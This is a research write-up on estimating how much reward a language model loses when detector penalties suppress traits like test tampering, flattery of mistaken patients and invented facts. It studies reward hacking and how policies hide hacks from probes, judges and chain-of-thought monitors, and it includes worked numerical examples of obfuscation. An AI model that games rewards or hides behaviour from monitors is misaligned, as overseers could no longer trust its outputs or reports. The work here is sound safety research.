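| Deception probe, standard threshold | 0.51 | 0.096 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Deception probe, loose threshold | 0.88 | 0.397 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| Judge, Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.035 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| Judge, Kimi K2.5 | 0.87 | 0.047 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

A very low false positive rate is of little use if the detector also misses most instances of the trait. To satisfy the condition at the strict threshold, the penalty would have to be eight times the reward for a correct program. None of these detectors satisfies it at 3.0, the usual penalty in those experiments. On problems that the model could not solve, tampering would have increased the expected reward from the start, before the policy learned to evade detection. A trait may therefore survive a penalised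 run because the penalty was too small, even if the policy never learned to hide it.

These rates describe the detector before training, and p can fall as the policy learns which trait-bearing responses escape detection. Cundy and Gleave gave a reward of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a detected lie, so detection lowers the reward for a lie by 3. If false positives are ignored, the condition is met when p is above one third. Yet one policy trained with a detector that initially caught 57% of lies ended up lying in 93% of its responses. The arithmetic is approximate because their detector influenced the policy indirectly, through preference labels and a reward model trained on them, but 57% is well above the threshold. The condition is best treated as a minimum and checked again with the p and f observed late in training.

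A very large penalty can distort the measured cost when the detector makes mistakes. In practice, a detector may mistake a particular style of correct solution for the trait. The policy will then give up that style, and the lost reward will be included in the measured cost even though the trait had nothing to do with it. False positives spread evenly across all trait-free responses would not have this effect, because they would not change which of those responses is best. Wong and colleagues compare the size of the penalty with the rest of the reward by dividing the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps, before hacking emerges. When they combined a proportional penalty with a weight of twice the correctness reward, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only incorrect answers. The measured cost of such a run would be huge, but it would not show how much reward the trait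 contributes.

Trying several penalty sizes is safer than trusting one. Roy and colleagues searched from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and Wong and colleagues tried 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for a correct program. If the measured reward cost changes sharply between neighbouring values, the penalty size is affecting the measurement, and the experimenter can't attribute the whole cost to the trait.

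Another option is to adjust the weight during training, as Tessler and colleagues did. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, trained simulated robots to use as little force as possible while keeping their reward above a set minimum. Their algorithm raises the weight on reward while the policy is below that minimum and lowers it once the minimum is met. The weight can grow very large early on and make learning unstable, so they rescaled the objective to keep it bounded. Applied to a trait, this method would estimate how little of the trait a policy needs to earn, say, 90% of the reward. It avoids the manual search, but the algorithm would minimise the detector's score, which a policy can lower by hiding the trait as well as by dropping it.

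### Choosing the comparison runs

The measured reward cost is the difference in reward between the penalised run and an unpenalised run. Both runs should use the same starting model, data, number of steps and KL coefficient. The unpenalised run also shows whether the trait emerges without the penalty. If it doesn't, the comparison can't measure the trait's reward cost.

Another useful run removes the reward for the trait. Wong and colleagues trained on the same programming problems with the loophole closed, so that overwriting the tests brought no reward. The reward reached in this run estimates how much the model can learn to earn honestly. If the penalised policy earns far more than that on the original reward, it may still have the trait. If it earns far less, the penalty has probably interfered with learning the task. An honest policy can still exceed the estimate, since in the earlier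 post, policies penalised with exact labels solved slightly more problems than those trained without the loophole.

Closing the loophole sometimes means changing the reward. In the biography task, the two versions differ only in that the flawed reward gives double weight to detail. Their training rewards have different scales, so experimenters have to score both policies on the same original reward to compare them.

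A run with a penalty assigned at random shows how much harm noise does by itself. Wong and colleagues simulated this with a detector at 50% accuracy, which flags half of all samples whether or not they have the trait. Because p equals f, the penalty puts no pressure on the trait, but it makes the reward much noisier. A penalty of 3.0 applied half the time has a standard deviation of 1.5, about as large as the standard deviation of the reward for honestly passing the tests, which is about 1.4 at a 35% solve rate. A real detector may flag far fewer samples, and at a 5% rate the random penalty's standard deviation is only about 0.65. For a fair control, the random penalty should therefore match the real one in size and frequency. Any reward lost in this run is due to noise, which an experimenter could otherwise mistake for an effect of suppressing the trait.

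### Running several seeds and keeping records

A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training problems. Runs that differ only in their seed can end very differently. In *Steering RL Training*, most runs ended with either no reward hacking or a hacking rate of 40–60%, and each kind of failure appeared in only one or two runs. If a failure occurs in one run out of five, the chance of not seeing it is about 50% with three seeds and about 11% with ten. The post used three seeds per setting, while Wong and colleagues later used ten. Running ten seeds of a penalised run and its three comparisons takes 320–480 GPU-hours at their 8–12 GPU-hours per run.

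Experimenters should report the reward loss for each seed as well as the average. If half the policies dropped the trait and lost 1.0 of reward while the other half hid it and lost nothing, the average loss of 0.5 describes neither group.

During training, the experimenter should log the original reward separately from the penalty, and the detector's score separately from the ground-truth label. The experimenter can then calculate p and f at every stage and see whether detection gets worse. The share of flagged or screened samples, the distance from the reference model and the rate of correct answers help to identify collapsed runs. Wong and colleagues count a run as degenerate if its rate of correct answers falls below half that of the starting model. The experimenter should also save responses and model checkpoints so that other detectors can be applied later.

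The final evaluation should test the policy with the loophole open, to measure how often it shows the trait, and with the loophole closed, to measure how well it does the intended task. Wong and colleagues also rename the test function in the coding evaluation, to distinguish a policy that overwrites whatever test it is given from one that has memorised a single name.

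## A worked case: penalising test tampering in a coding task

Aria Wong, advised by Neel Nanda and Joshua Engels, first used the test-overwriting loophole in a blog post of December 2025, almost a year before their full paper. Some of the penalised runs used an exact label to decide which responses lost reward, and others used a detector that made mistakes. The trait was the same in all of them, so if the model appears to lose more reward by giving up tampering in one group of runs than in the other, the difference comes from the detector or from chance.

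### The task and the comparison runs

The researchers wanted training alone to produce the tampering, so they did not fine-tune the model to cheat beforehand. The prompt named the test function but did not mention that the model could replace it. Before training, Qwen3-4B overwrote or tried to overwrite the tests in only 0.09% of responses.

The problems came from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The researchers dropped those that the model already solved in all 16 attempts, which left 992 for training. Before training, the model solved about 20% of these and about 12% of 113 separate test problems. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 16 responses to each of 16 problems per step, or about 51,000 responses. Manifund's *mitigating reward hacking through rl training interventions*, a funding request for the study's computing costs, lists a total of $7,909. One outside user comments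 there that the code replicates, but gives no figures.

The researchers ran every setting with three seeds. They measured each trained policy's hacking rate with the loophole open, and its solve rate (the share of attempts that passed the real tests) with the loophole closed. The baseline is the comparison run trained with the loophole closed throughout.

In every unpenalised run, the model began to exploit the loophole within about 80–100 steps. The trained policies had a hacking rate of about 79%, compared with about 0% for the baseline. In some runs, the model at first solved problems while also overwriting the tests, but later solved fewer and fewer problems. The hacking rate also depended on the prompt, and was only about 21% in a single run whose prompt explained that the tests raise an error when a solution fails.

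### No measurable loss of performance with exact labels

With a penalty based on the exact label, the hacking rate stayed at about 0%. When the researchers instead screened out responses with that label, the rate was 0.9%. Both groups of policies solved more test problems than the baseline, and the differences were significant at the 1% level. The study therefore found no sign that reducing tampering made the model worse at programming.

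The same change greatly reduced the original reward. The unpenalised policies passed the tests they faced on at least 93% of problems, mostly by hacking. At 3.0 points per pass, they earned about 2.8 points per problem. A policy that has stopped tampering earns the 3.0 points only when it solves the problem. If it solves 20% of problems, a round figure for illustration, it averages 0.6 points. The measured reward cost is then about 2.2 points per problem, all of it previously earned by programs that did not work.

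The penalised policies' advantage over the baseline is harder to explain, because closing the loophole and penalising its use should lead to roughly the same policy. The researchers suggested two possible explanations but tested neither. Something like tampering may have persisted in the baseline runs, where it earned no reward and they had no good way to count it. Or tampering may go along with poor reasoning in general, so that discouraging tampering also improves reasoning.

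The gain could also be due to chance. The significance test averaged the scores for each problem over three seeds and ten attempts per seed, then compared the averages problem by problem. This accounts for differences between problems, but it doesn't measure how much the result would change with three new training runs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an abstract from a workshop at ICLR 2026, claims only that the best interventions performed comparably to training without the loophole. It is therefore safer to conclude that there was no measurable loss than that there was a gain.

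*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* offers some support. Its method penalises the policy for changing the probabilities it assigns to the words of the prompt, but does not penalise its responses. On three tasks, hacking rates stayed under 3% where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%, and accuracy on the real task held steady or improved. The method uses no detector, so false positives could not have lowered the accuracy or hidden a loss.

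### How a poor detector makes a trait look expensive

With the randomly flipped labels, which were 90% or 70% accurate, penalties prevented more hacking than screening did, but they also lowered the solve rate more. The runs with exact labels show that a model can stop tampering without giving up programming ability, but an experimenter who saw only the penalised runs with 70% accurate labels might conclude the opposite.

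Penalties do harm partly because they can discourage correct code. GRPO gives each response a single score, and nothing else in the training identifies which lines of the program earned it. When the detector wrongly flags a correct program, training makes the whole program less likely, including the lines that solved the problem. With the penalty of 3.0, a flagged correct program earned 0.5, the same as an unflagged wrong program earned for compiling.

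If the errors are random, correct programs still earn 3.0 more than wrong ones on average, because the detector flags both equally often. But the penalties make rewards more variable, and GRPO divides by that variability. A rough calculation shows the effect for a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, ignoring any tampering:

| Share of innocent responses flagged | Standard deviation of reward | Advantage of a correct program, in standard deviations |
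|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.6 |

With 70% accurate labels, the push towards correct programs is about a third weaker than with exact labels, so the model learns programming more slowly and solves fewer problems after a fixed number of steps. This shortfall in the penalised run raises the measured reward cost without changing the true one. Longer training could make up some of the shortfall.

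Longer training does not help when the detector's errors follow a pattern. In an invented example, a model can solve 25% of its problems, but a fifth of those require a helper function, and the detector wrongly flags every helper function as tampering. With a penalty of 3.0, a correct program with a helper function earns 0.5, no more than a wrong program without one. Because the reward no longer favours solving these problems, the model stops writing helper functions and its solve rate drops to 20%. An experimenter would wrongly attribute the five-percentage-point loss to tampering.

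Screening avoids penalising innocent responses but leaves fewer responses to train on. Suppose a detector wrongly flags half of all innocent responses, so that about 8 of the 16 responses to a problem remain. If the model solves that problem 10% of the time, the chance that at least one correct program remains falls from 81% to 57%. Without a correct program, the remaining responses usually all earn the same reward, so they give GRPO no training signal.

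When a detector removes many responses, the hacks it misses can also make up most of the remaining batch. In one run that screened with a probe, the probe's accuracy started high and then fell sharply, until it was removing more than half of all responses. Hacks then made up the great majority of the remaining responses, and the policy learned to tamper. In a run that screened with a judge, the judge ended up removing nearly all responses, and almost all of the few that remained were hacks.

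### The probe, the judge and the effect of accuracy

The probe in this study was a simple classifier trained on responses from policies that already hacked. When it was used as a penalty, the hacking rate was 0%, and no run produced more than three hacks in about 51,000 responses. Yet the probe classified only 80% of responses correctly during training. Because there were almost no hacks to miss, nearly all its mistakes must have been false positives, so it was penalising about a fifth of innocent responses.

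The randomly flipped labels with 90% accuracy had half as many errors, but one of the three penalised runs still learned to hack because the penalty was too small given the share of hacks that escaped it. The researchers suggest the probe may have detected early signs of tampering, before the model produced a complete hack. If so, some of its false positives were useful, although an experimenter can't tell which from the accuracy alone.

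The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It was right about 67% of the time on held-out examples and about 50% of the time during training. It caught roughly 85–95% of the hacks, so its main fault was flagging responses that contained no hack. In a run with few hacks, 50% accuracy means it flagged about half of those responses. The penalty still protected against hacking, but the policies solved far fewer problems than those trained with the probe or the exact label. When the researchers used the same judge for screening, the policies learned to hack in two of three runs.

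With this judge, a naive comparison would therefore suggest that penalising tampering substantially reduces programming ability, while with the exact label it would show no reduction. The control run with random penalties would reveal only the part of the loss that comes from noise, not the part that comes from systematic errors, such as those involving helper functions in the invented example.

Across detectors, the solve rate after training rose with the detector's average accuracy during training (correlation 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties). At the same detector accuracy, the solve rate was 2.3 percentage points higher in screening runs than in penalised runs (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). That is a useful gain for a model that started at about 12%, though the interval is wide.

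These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Five detectors with three seeds each give fifteen runs per method, but runs that share a detector tend to have similar accuracy, so there are only about five distinct accuracy levels to compare. The researchers also measured accuracy on responses from the policy in training. If the policy starts hacking, that may lower both the detector's accuracy and the solve rate, which would produce a correlation even if false positives did no harm. The runs with randomly flipped labels are better causal evidence because the researchers set the accuracy themselves.

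### What differences between seeds can hide

The detector's accuracy did not significantly predict whether a run would end in hacking. Four screening runs and one penalised run finished with hacking rates above 20%, and some of these runs had fairly accurate detectors. The penalised runs with 90% accurate labels had an average hacking rate of 15%, which is consistent with one run at about 45% and two near zero.

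The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, in which the developer trains the model with a prompt that encourages reward hacking, then removes the prompt. The model is meant to associate hacking with the prompt and behave well without it. Some of the resulting policies seldom hacked in the test, while others hacked almost all the time. The method can't replace a penalised run for measuring reward cost, because the policy keeps earning reward through the trait throughout training.

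In the runs that ended in hacking, detector accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the first ten steps and the last ten. In the other runs it fell slightly or rose a little. We would expect this if the policies were learning to escape detection, but the researchers warned that they had too few runs to be sure that the fall was connected with hacking, or that evasion caused it.

Accuracy could also fall because hacks become more common. It combines the true and false positive rates, so it changes with the share of hacks even if both rates stay fixed. In the coding task of the 2026 paper, Qwen3-235B caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of innocent responses. At those rates, its accuracy would be 96.5% with no hacks and about 73% if 80% of responses were hacks, a fall of more than 23 points without any evasion. For a judge like Claude Haiku, which catches most hacks and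 flags many innocent responses, accuracy would rise instead. Only a fall in the true positive rate would suggest that the policy is escaping detection.

### Ten seeds and longer runs

For their November 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues repeated the coding experiment with ten seeds, 400 steps and a larger set of test problems. Screening with the exact label failed in four of the ten runs, even though it removed every hack from the updates. The original study had seen no failures in three runs, but that would happen about 22% of the time even if the true failure rate were 40%. The longer training also meant that overwriting on solved problems, which the label did not cover, had more time to turn into hacking.

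They also compared random errors with the errors of real detectors. Before training, their probe was right about 76% of the time and their judge about 86%, but randomly flipped labels with 70% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved the solve rate at least as well as these detectors. A policy can learn the patterns in a probe's or judge's mistakes, which random errors lack.

Most runs penalised by the probe or the judge ended in hacking. The final solve rate was slightly above the untrained model's with the judge and slightly below it with the probe, and well below the baseline in both cases. Most of these policies learned to tamper instead of learning to program, so the shortfall from the baseline does not measure how much giving up tampering lowers the solve rate.

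The choice of judge alone made a large difference. Policies penalised by Qwen3-235B solved 12.7% of the test problems, while those penalised by GLM 5.1, a larger language model, solved 19.4%. Before training, both judges caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged about 4% of innocent responses, so an experimenter could not have predicted the gap from these rates.

In one run by Wong and colleagues, the policy never began to hack, but a probe with a loose threshold wrongly flagged about 60% of its responses at the start. By step 400 the probe flagged almost none. Its true positive rate on a stored set of hacks from other runs had also fallen, from 89% to 48%, so the drop in false positives did not mean that the probe had become more accurate. Penalties for innocent responses had changed the policy's internal activations enough to make the probe much less useful. If hacking had begun later, the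 probe would probably have missed about half of it.

Tampering also emerged more often on harder problems. On the standard training set, where the model initially solved 20% of problems, every unpenalised run ended in hacking. On an easier set, where it initially solved 49%, only 60% of runs did, and doubling the training length hardly changed the result. A measurement made on hard problems may therefore not apply to easy ones.

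Wong and colleagues conclude that none of their methods completely stopped reward hacking without affecting performance. This conclusion is more cautious than the 2025 result with exact labels. They also note that they studied one small model, with loopholes they knew about and could label, and that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways.

### Medical chat and biographies

In an abstract for a workshop at ICML 2026, Wong and colleagues reported that improved detectors had cut reward hacking in the medical chat and biography tasks from 70–100% to 0%. The November paper reports only that some of the interventions brought the rate down to its level before training. In the medical chat, that level is above zero because Qwen3-4B already sometimes agrees with a mistaken patient.

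A standard probe penalty did not reduce agreement with mistaken patients, and a standard judge penalty reduced it only partly. The researchers then lowered the detectors' thresholds so that they caught more, and replaced the hardest questions with easier ones. They also used the probe for screening instead of penalties, and used a stronger model as the judge. With these changes, the agreement rate was 22.4 percentage points lower than in unpenalised runs with the probe and 23.2 points lower with the judge. Both results match training without the loophole. On questions with no suggested diagnosis, performance was 1.2 points lower with the probe and no lower with the judge.

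The small loss of medical accuracy with the probe is striking because its new threshold wrongly flagged 48% of innocent responses in validation, so screening may have removed nearly half of them from the updates. Used as a penalty, a detector like that could have made it look as if giving up flattery meant losing a lot of reward.

For the biographies, the paper gives enough information to calculate a measured reward cost. The intended reward counts detail, correctness and quality equally, while the original reward counts detail twice. Both include a small deduction for overly simple prose.

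| | Unpenalised | Best judge | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Correctness | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Original reward | 2.42 | 1.64 | 2.23 |
| Intended reward | 1.46 | 1.25 | 1.36 |

With the best judge, the hallucination rate fell by 86.2 percentage points, which eliminated the trait by the researchers' definition. Reward fell from 2.42 to 1.64, a drop of 0.78, or about a third. This drop only approximates the penalty's effect on reward, because the runs with the judge also trained on easier biographies.

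The intended reward also fell, by 0.21, but this does not show that the biographies got worse. The unpenalised policy scores well on that measure because it includes a lot of detail, but the reference text supports only 11% of its claims. That share is 32% for policies trained with the judge and 49% for those trained without the loophole. The policies trained with the judge may therefore be less accurate than training without the loophole would have made them, either because of false positives or because the penalty discouraged detail of any kind.

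With the best probe, the measured reward cost is 0.19, which suggests that the policies could stop hallucinating and lose almost no reward. But the hallucination rate in those runs fell by only 9 points, so the policies kept most of their reward by continuing to invent facts.

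## How obfuscation makes a costly trait look free

The cost of 0.19 measured with the best probe in the biography task reflects how little reward a policy could give up and still satisfy the probe, which is a different quantity from the reward that invented facts bring. A short derivation shows when a penalised run measures the first quantity instead of the second, and how large the error can be. The derivation is not a published result, but it needs only the definitions of reward cost and penalty given above.

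### The cheaper way to avoid the penalty

Let D(π) be the share of a policy's responses that the detector flags. The experimenter would like to train on J(π) − λT(π), but T is usually unknown during training, so the run maximises

J(π) − λD(π)

If λ is large, the best policy under this objective is one that the detector never flags. Such a policy either lacks the trait or has it in a form that the detector misses. Suppose for now that the detector never flags an innocent response. The best policy without the trait then pays no penalty, and its original reward is c below the best attainable. Let h, the cost of hiding, be the corresponding loss for the best policy that has the trait but is never flagged. Training favours whichever of these two policies loses less. If both the penalised and the unpenalised run reach their optimum,

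measured cost = min(c, h)

In the test-editing example, the agent earns 0.90 if it always edits the tests and 0.80 if it never does, so the true reward cost is c = 0.10. Now suppose it can also make edits that the detector never flags, but these hidden edits make only 40% of its failed solutions pass, instead of half. It then passes the 80% of tasks that it solves and another 8% that it doesn't, and earns 0.88. If the penalised agent switches to hidden edits, the measured reward cost is therefore 0.02 instead of 0.10.

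| λ | Open editing | Hidden editing | No editing | Best policy | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | open editing | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.80 | hidden editing | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.80 | hidden editing | 0.02 |
| 5 | −4.10 | 0.88 | 0.80 | hidden editing | 0.02 |

Any λ above 0.10 made honesty the best policy when the penalty was on the trait itself, but no λ does when the penalty is on the detector's score. The c/λ bound now limits only how often the detector flags the policy, not how much of the trait remains. At λ = 2, the detector would flag the best policy in at most 1% of tasks, even if that policy edited the tests in every task.

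A real detector will usually catch some of the hidden edits. If it flags them at a rate q and flags innocent responses at a rate f, the earlier condition on the size of the penalty becomes

λ(q − f) > c − h

Here c − h is 0.08, so with f = 1%, λ must exceed 2 if q is 5% and 8 if q is 2%. But a larger penalty makes it worth giving up a little more reward to hide the trait better, so q may fall as λ rises.

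Hiding a trait may be easy in some tasks and hard in others. Suppose that dropping the trait lowers reward by 0.10 in every task, while hiding it has no effect on reward in half of the tasks and lowers it by 0.30 in the rest. Dropping the trait everywhere loses 0.10 on average, and hiding it everywhere loses 0.15. A policy that hides it in the easy half and drops it in the other half loses only 0.05. This policy still has the trait and is never flagged, so h = 0.05 and the formula holds. But the trait is gone from half of the tasks, and an experimenter with ground-truth labels only for those tasks would conclude that the penalty had worked and that the trait was worth 0.05.

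### Why a zero is harder to interpret than a loss

The smaller of c and h is positive only if both are. Under the assumptions made so far, a positive measured cost is therefore evidence that the objective requires the trait, and c is at least as large as the measurement. A measured cost of zero can mean that the trait is unnecessary, that the policy can hide it without losing reward, or that the penalty was too small to change anything, as in the first row of the table. In the third case the detector's score stays high. In the first two, the original reward holds steady and the detector's score falls to zero, so the training logs can look the same.

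A measured reward cost of zero is weaker evidence that a trait is unnecessary when the policy is more likely to have hidden the trait. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that the objective does or doesn't require a trait, and believes that a policy would find a way to hide a required trait without losing reward 60% of the time. After measuring a cost of zero, the developer should still give about 38% probability to the trait being required. If hiding had only a 5% chance of succeeding, that probability would be about 5%. The developer can't determine from the measurement alone which case applies.

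A small positive cost can mislead in a similar way. A developer who measures a cost of 0.02 in the test-editing example might decide to accept the lower reward, keep the penalty and leave the flawed reward in place. The trained agent would still edit the tests in every task, but it would no longer be flagged.

### When the formula fails

As with the wrongly flagged helper functions, false positives can push the measured cost above c. Suppose an honest agent that avoids false alarms earns 0.74 instead of 0.80. An honest policy that is never flagged now loses 0.16, made up of the true cost of 0.10 and another 0.06 for avoiding false alarms. Writing *a* for this extra loss, the formula becomes

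measured cost = min(c + *a*, h)

If hiding the trait lowers reward by more than 0.16, the experimenter measures 0.16 and overstates the reward cost. If the trait is only correlated with the reward, so that c = 0, the experimenter may measure 0.06 and wrongly conclude that the trait is needed for the objective. How strongly a positive reward cost suggests that a trait is needed therefore depends on the false positive rate.

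False positives can also lead an agent to obfuscate the trait instead of removing it. Suppose hiding the edits lowers reward by 0.12 and stopping them lowers it by 0.10. An agent facing an accurate detector then does better to stop. With the false positives, stopping lowers reward by 0.16, so hiding becomes the better choice. An experimenter who lowers the detector's threshold to catch more of the trait may cause this switch, because a lower threshold usually flags more innocent responses too.

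A shortfall in either run still distorts the result. For instance, if the unpenalised run ends 0.05 short of its best, the measured cost in the test-editing example is −0.03.

A short training run can also make the measurement more accurate by accident. An agent can learn to hide its edits only if it sometimes makes a hidden edit and is rewarded for it. If that hasn't happened by the end of a short run, the agent may finish honest, with a reward of 0.80, and the experimenter correctly measures a cost of 0.10. In a longer run, the agent may discover hidden edits, raising its reward to 0.88 and lowering the measured cost to 0.02. From the reward alone, the experimenter can't tell this agent from one that is gradually learning to solve the problems honestly. Extra training helps an agent that hasn't finished learning the task, but it also gives the agent more time to learn to hide its edits.

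### Why a detector rarely ranks policies as the trait would

The example depends on one convenient policy that beats honesty under the detector-based penalty but would lose to it under an exact one. A theorem about reward functions suggests that such policies are hard to rule out. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a developer can safely train on one reward function, a proxy, in place of another. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite order, and unhackable otherwise.

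One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, though the owner would prefer the latter. If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, the reward never ranks a cleaning plan above one the owner prefers. Leaving out the kitchen is then harmless in this sense, as long as each plan either includes a room or doesn't.

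The proxy stops being harmless if the robot can also choose at random. It gives 1.0 to a robot that always cleans only the attic and 0.9 to one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, while the owner values them at 1.0 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning some policy and every policy reached by slightly changing its action probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

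The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Each reward function therefore has a fixed direction of steepest increase in the space of these frequencies. Unless the two reward functions share that direction, some small change of policy raises one expected reward and lowers the other. The problem remains among good policies, because the set of all policies within some margin of the best reward also contains an open subset.

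In a penalised run, the proxy is J − λD and the experimenter's intended objective is J − λT. At λ = 0.20, the hidden editor scores 0.88 under the proxy and 0.68 under the intended objective, while the honest agent scores 0.80 under both, so the two objectives rank the agents differently. The theorem implies that such disagreements are absent only when the detector's errors leave the whole ranking of policies unchanged.

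A detector with purely random errors acts like an exact penalty with a smaller weight. If it flags trait-bearing responses with probability p and innocent ones with probability f, whatever form they take, then D = f + (p − f)T, and training on J − λD is equivalent to training with an exact penalty of weight λ(p − f). With p = 0.9, f = 0.1 and λ = 0.20, the effective weight is 0.16, which is still enough to make honesty the best policy in the example. The policy can't evade such a detector by changing the trait's form, because every form is equally likely to be flagged. This fits the coding runs, in which randomly flipped labels worked at least as well as real detectors.

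Skalse and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, that for finite sets of policies every reward function has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by excluding sets whose policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line. The result guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists, but not that a given detector produces one. The three policies in the test-editing example are a finite set on which this detector fails.

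The theorem covers finite environments with rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so the set of policies it can represent may not contain an open subset, in which case the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition "arguably too strict", since a single misranked pair of policies makes two rewards hackable even if training never comes near those policies. A hackable proxy therefore makes obfuscation possible but not inevitable.

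*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. The proxy counts as hackable if optimising it yields a policy with lower true reward than the reference. If the reference is a starting model that solves half of the tasks and never edits the tests, it scores 0.50 on the intended objective. With a trait weight of 0.20, the hidden editor scores 0.68, so training has improved the model. With a weight of 0.50, it scores 0.38, so training has made the model worse. Whether the run counts as hacked under this definition therefore depends on how much the developer minds the trait.

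### Penalising thoughts of reward hacking

The problem became widely known through 2025 work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who penalised a coding model when a monitor found signs of reward hacking in its chain of thought. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) reports that this model passed tests honestly more often than one trained without the penalty, but still cheated. It also reports that the monitor caught nearly all of the unpenalised model's cheating but almost none of the penalised model's.

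The meaning of a reward cost measured in that run would depend on how the experimenter defines the trait. If the trait is reward hacking, the penalised model's score still includes points from hacks that the monitor missed. The difference between the two models' scores then combines the reward lost by hiding some hacks with the reward lost by giving up others. A small difference would not show that the model can earn its reward without hacking, because the model would still be hacking. In the formula's terms, the run would mostly have estimated h.

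The same comparison may be valid if the trait is the visible thought about hacking. The model stopped writing thoughts that the monitor recognised, so a small loss of reward would show that the objective doesn't require them. An experimenter who penalises these thoughts to learn about hacking itself therefore measures how much reward the model loses without the thoughts, rather than without the hacking.

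Xu also describes coding runs in which a stronger grader penalised test manipulation itself, and the model did not learn to cheat. The original reward lost in such a run would better estimate the reward cost of cheating, because the penalty applies to the behaviour rather than to its description.

### Why behaviour can jump

Xu offers a mathematical account of why a model under a growing penalty may switch abruptly from one kind of behaviour to another, rather than becoming slightly more honest with each increase. A small change in the reward function can shift the value of the best policy only slightly, but it can change which policy is best. When two policies are tied, an arbitrarily small change in reward is enough to make either of them strictly better.

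The size of the jump does not depend on the size of the change. If a policy divides its choices equally among *m* tied actions, breaking the tie in favour of one moves (*m* − 1)/*m* of the probability to that action. This is half for two actions and 90% for ten.

In the test-editing example, open and hidden editing earn the same penalised score at λ = 0.02. Just below this value, the best policy edits openly in every task, and just above it, the best policy hides every edit. The best attainable penalised score changes without a jump, falling gradually from 0.90 to 0.88 as λ rises to 0.02 and then staying at 0.88. The detector's score drops from 1 to 0, but it would also do so if the policy had lost an unnecessary trait.

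Obfuscation weakens the usual check of trying several penalty sizes, which can expose a measurement that depends on the size chosen. In the table above, the measured cost stays at 0.02 for every λ from 0.05 to 5. A stable result like this indicates that the policy has settled on one way of avoiding the penalty, which may be obfuscation.

Xu presents the OpenAI result as an example of such a cliff. Penalising recognisable thoughts made open cheating less attractive but left other high-reward strategies in place, and the model moved to one of them. This interpretation is plausible but hard to test. Xu acknowledges that the size of the change in reward is unknown, and a large penalty could produce a large change in behaviour without any near-tie. The propositions also compare optimal policies, whereas training changes a model through many small updates, so a jump between optima may appear as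 a shift over hundreds of steps. Skalse and colleagues cite some independent evidence of sudden change from earlier experiments, in which the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

Xu proves that entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping the policy's choices random, restores a smooth relationship between reward and policy. The policy still shifts towards hiding the trait, but gradually as the penalty λ grows. With an entropy weight of 0.02 and one choice per task among the three options, the example agent chooses hidden editing 38% of the time at λ = 0.01, 50% at λ = 0.02 and 87% at λ = 0.06. Honest behaviour stays below 2% however large λ becomes. Because the shift is gradual, an experimenter who saves checkpoints at several penalty sizes is more likely to find responses that are only half hidden.

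### Obfuscation without a penalty on reasoning

One natural response to the OpenAI result is to penalise only the model's outputs and keep its reasoning as independent evidence. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that this can also fail, through two mechanisms. First, a model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and produce safe-looking reasoning, since the same network writes both. Second, the model's answer depends on the reasoning before it, so safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely. When the answer is rewarded, training reinforces the whole response, including the reasoning, even though the detector never reads that part.

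The same work introduces a mitigation for each mechanism and reports that these give a better combination of monitorability (how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour) and task performance than ordinary training. The mitigations can therefore make output penalties less damaging, but hiding the reasoning from the detector isn't enough on its own.

The comparison run can have the same problem. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found that reasoning could become obfuscated even when training put no pressure on it. One of their environments is a coding task in which the model sees two of three tests and is rewarded for passing those two, so it can earn full reward with a program that works only for the visible cases. The third test shows whether the program solves the general problem.

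Anwar and colleagues analyse what a monitor can learn from reasoning by using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let I be the information that the chain of thought carries about the trait beyond what the prompt reveals. They prove that reading the reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I). The gain is therefore at most 20 percentage points if I is 0.02, in natural-logarithm units, and zero if I is zero.

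Reasoning can be connected to the answer without revealing whether the answer has the trait. For example, a chain of thought might determine how a program is organised and which functions it uses without revealing whether the program works only for the visible tests. Anwar and colleagues therefore treat information about the output as necessary but not sufficient for monitoring. A real monitor can also miss information that the reasoning contains, either by misreading how the reasoning leads to the output or by misjudging whether the output has the trait. Anwar and colleagues expect the second kind of error to dominate for current language models, which have little ability to encode hidden messages in their reasoning.

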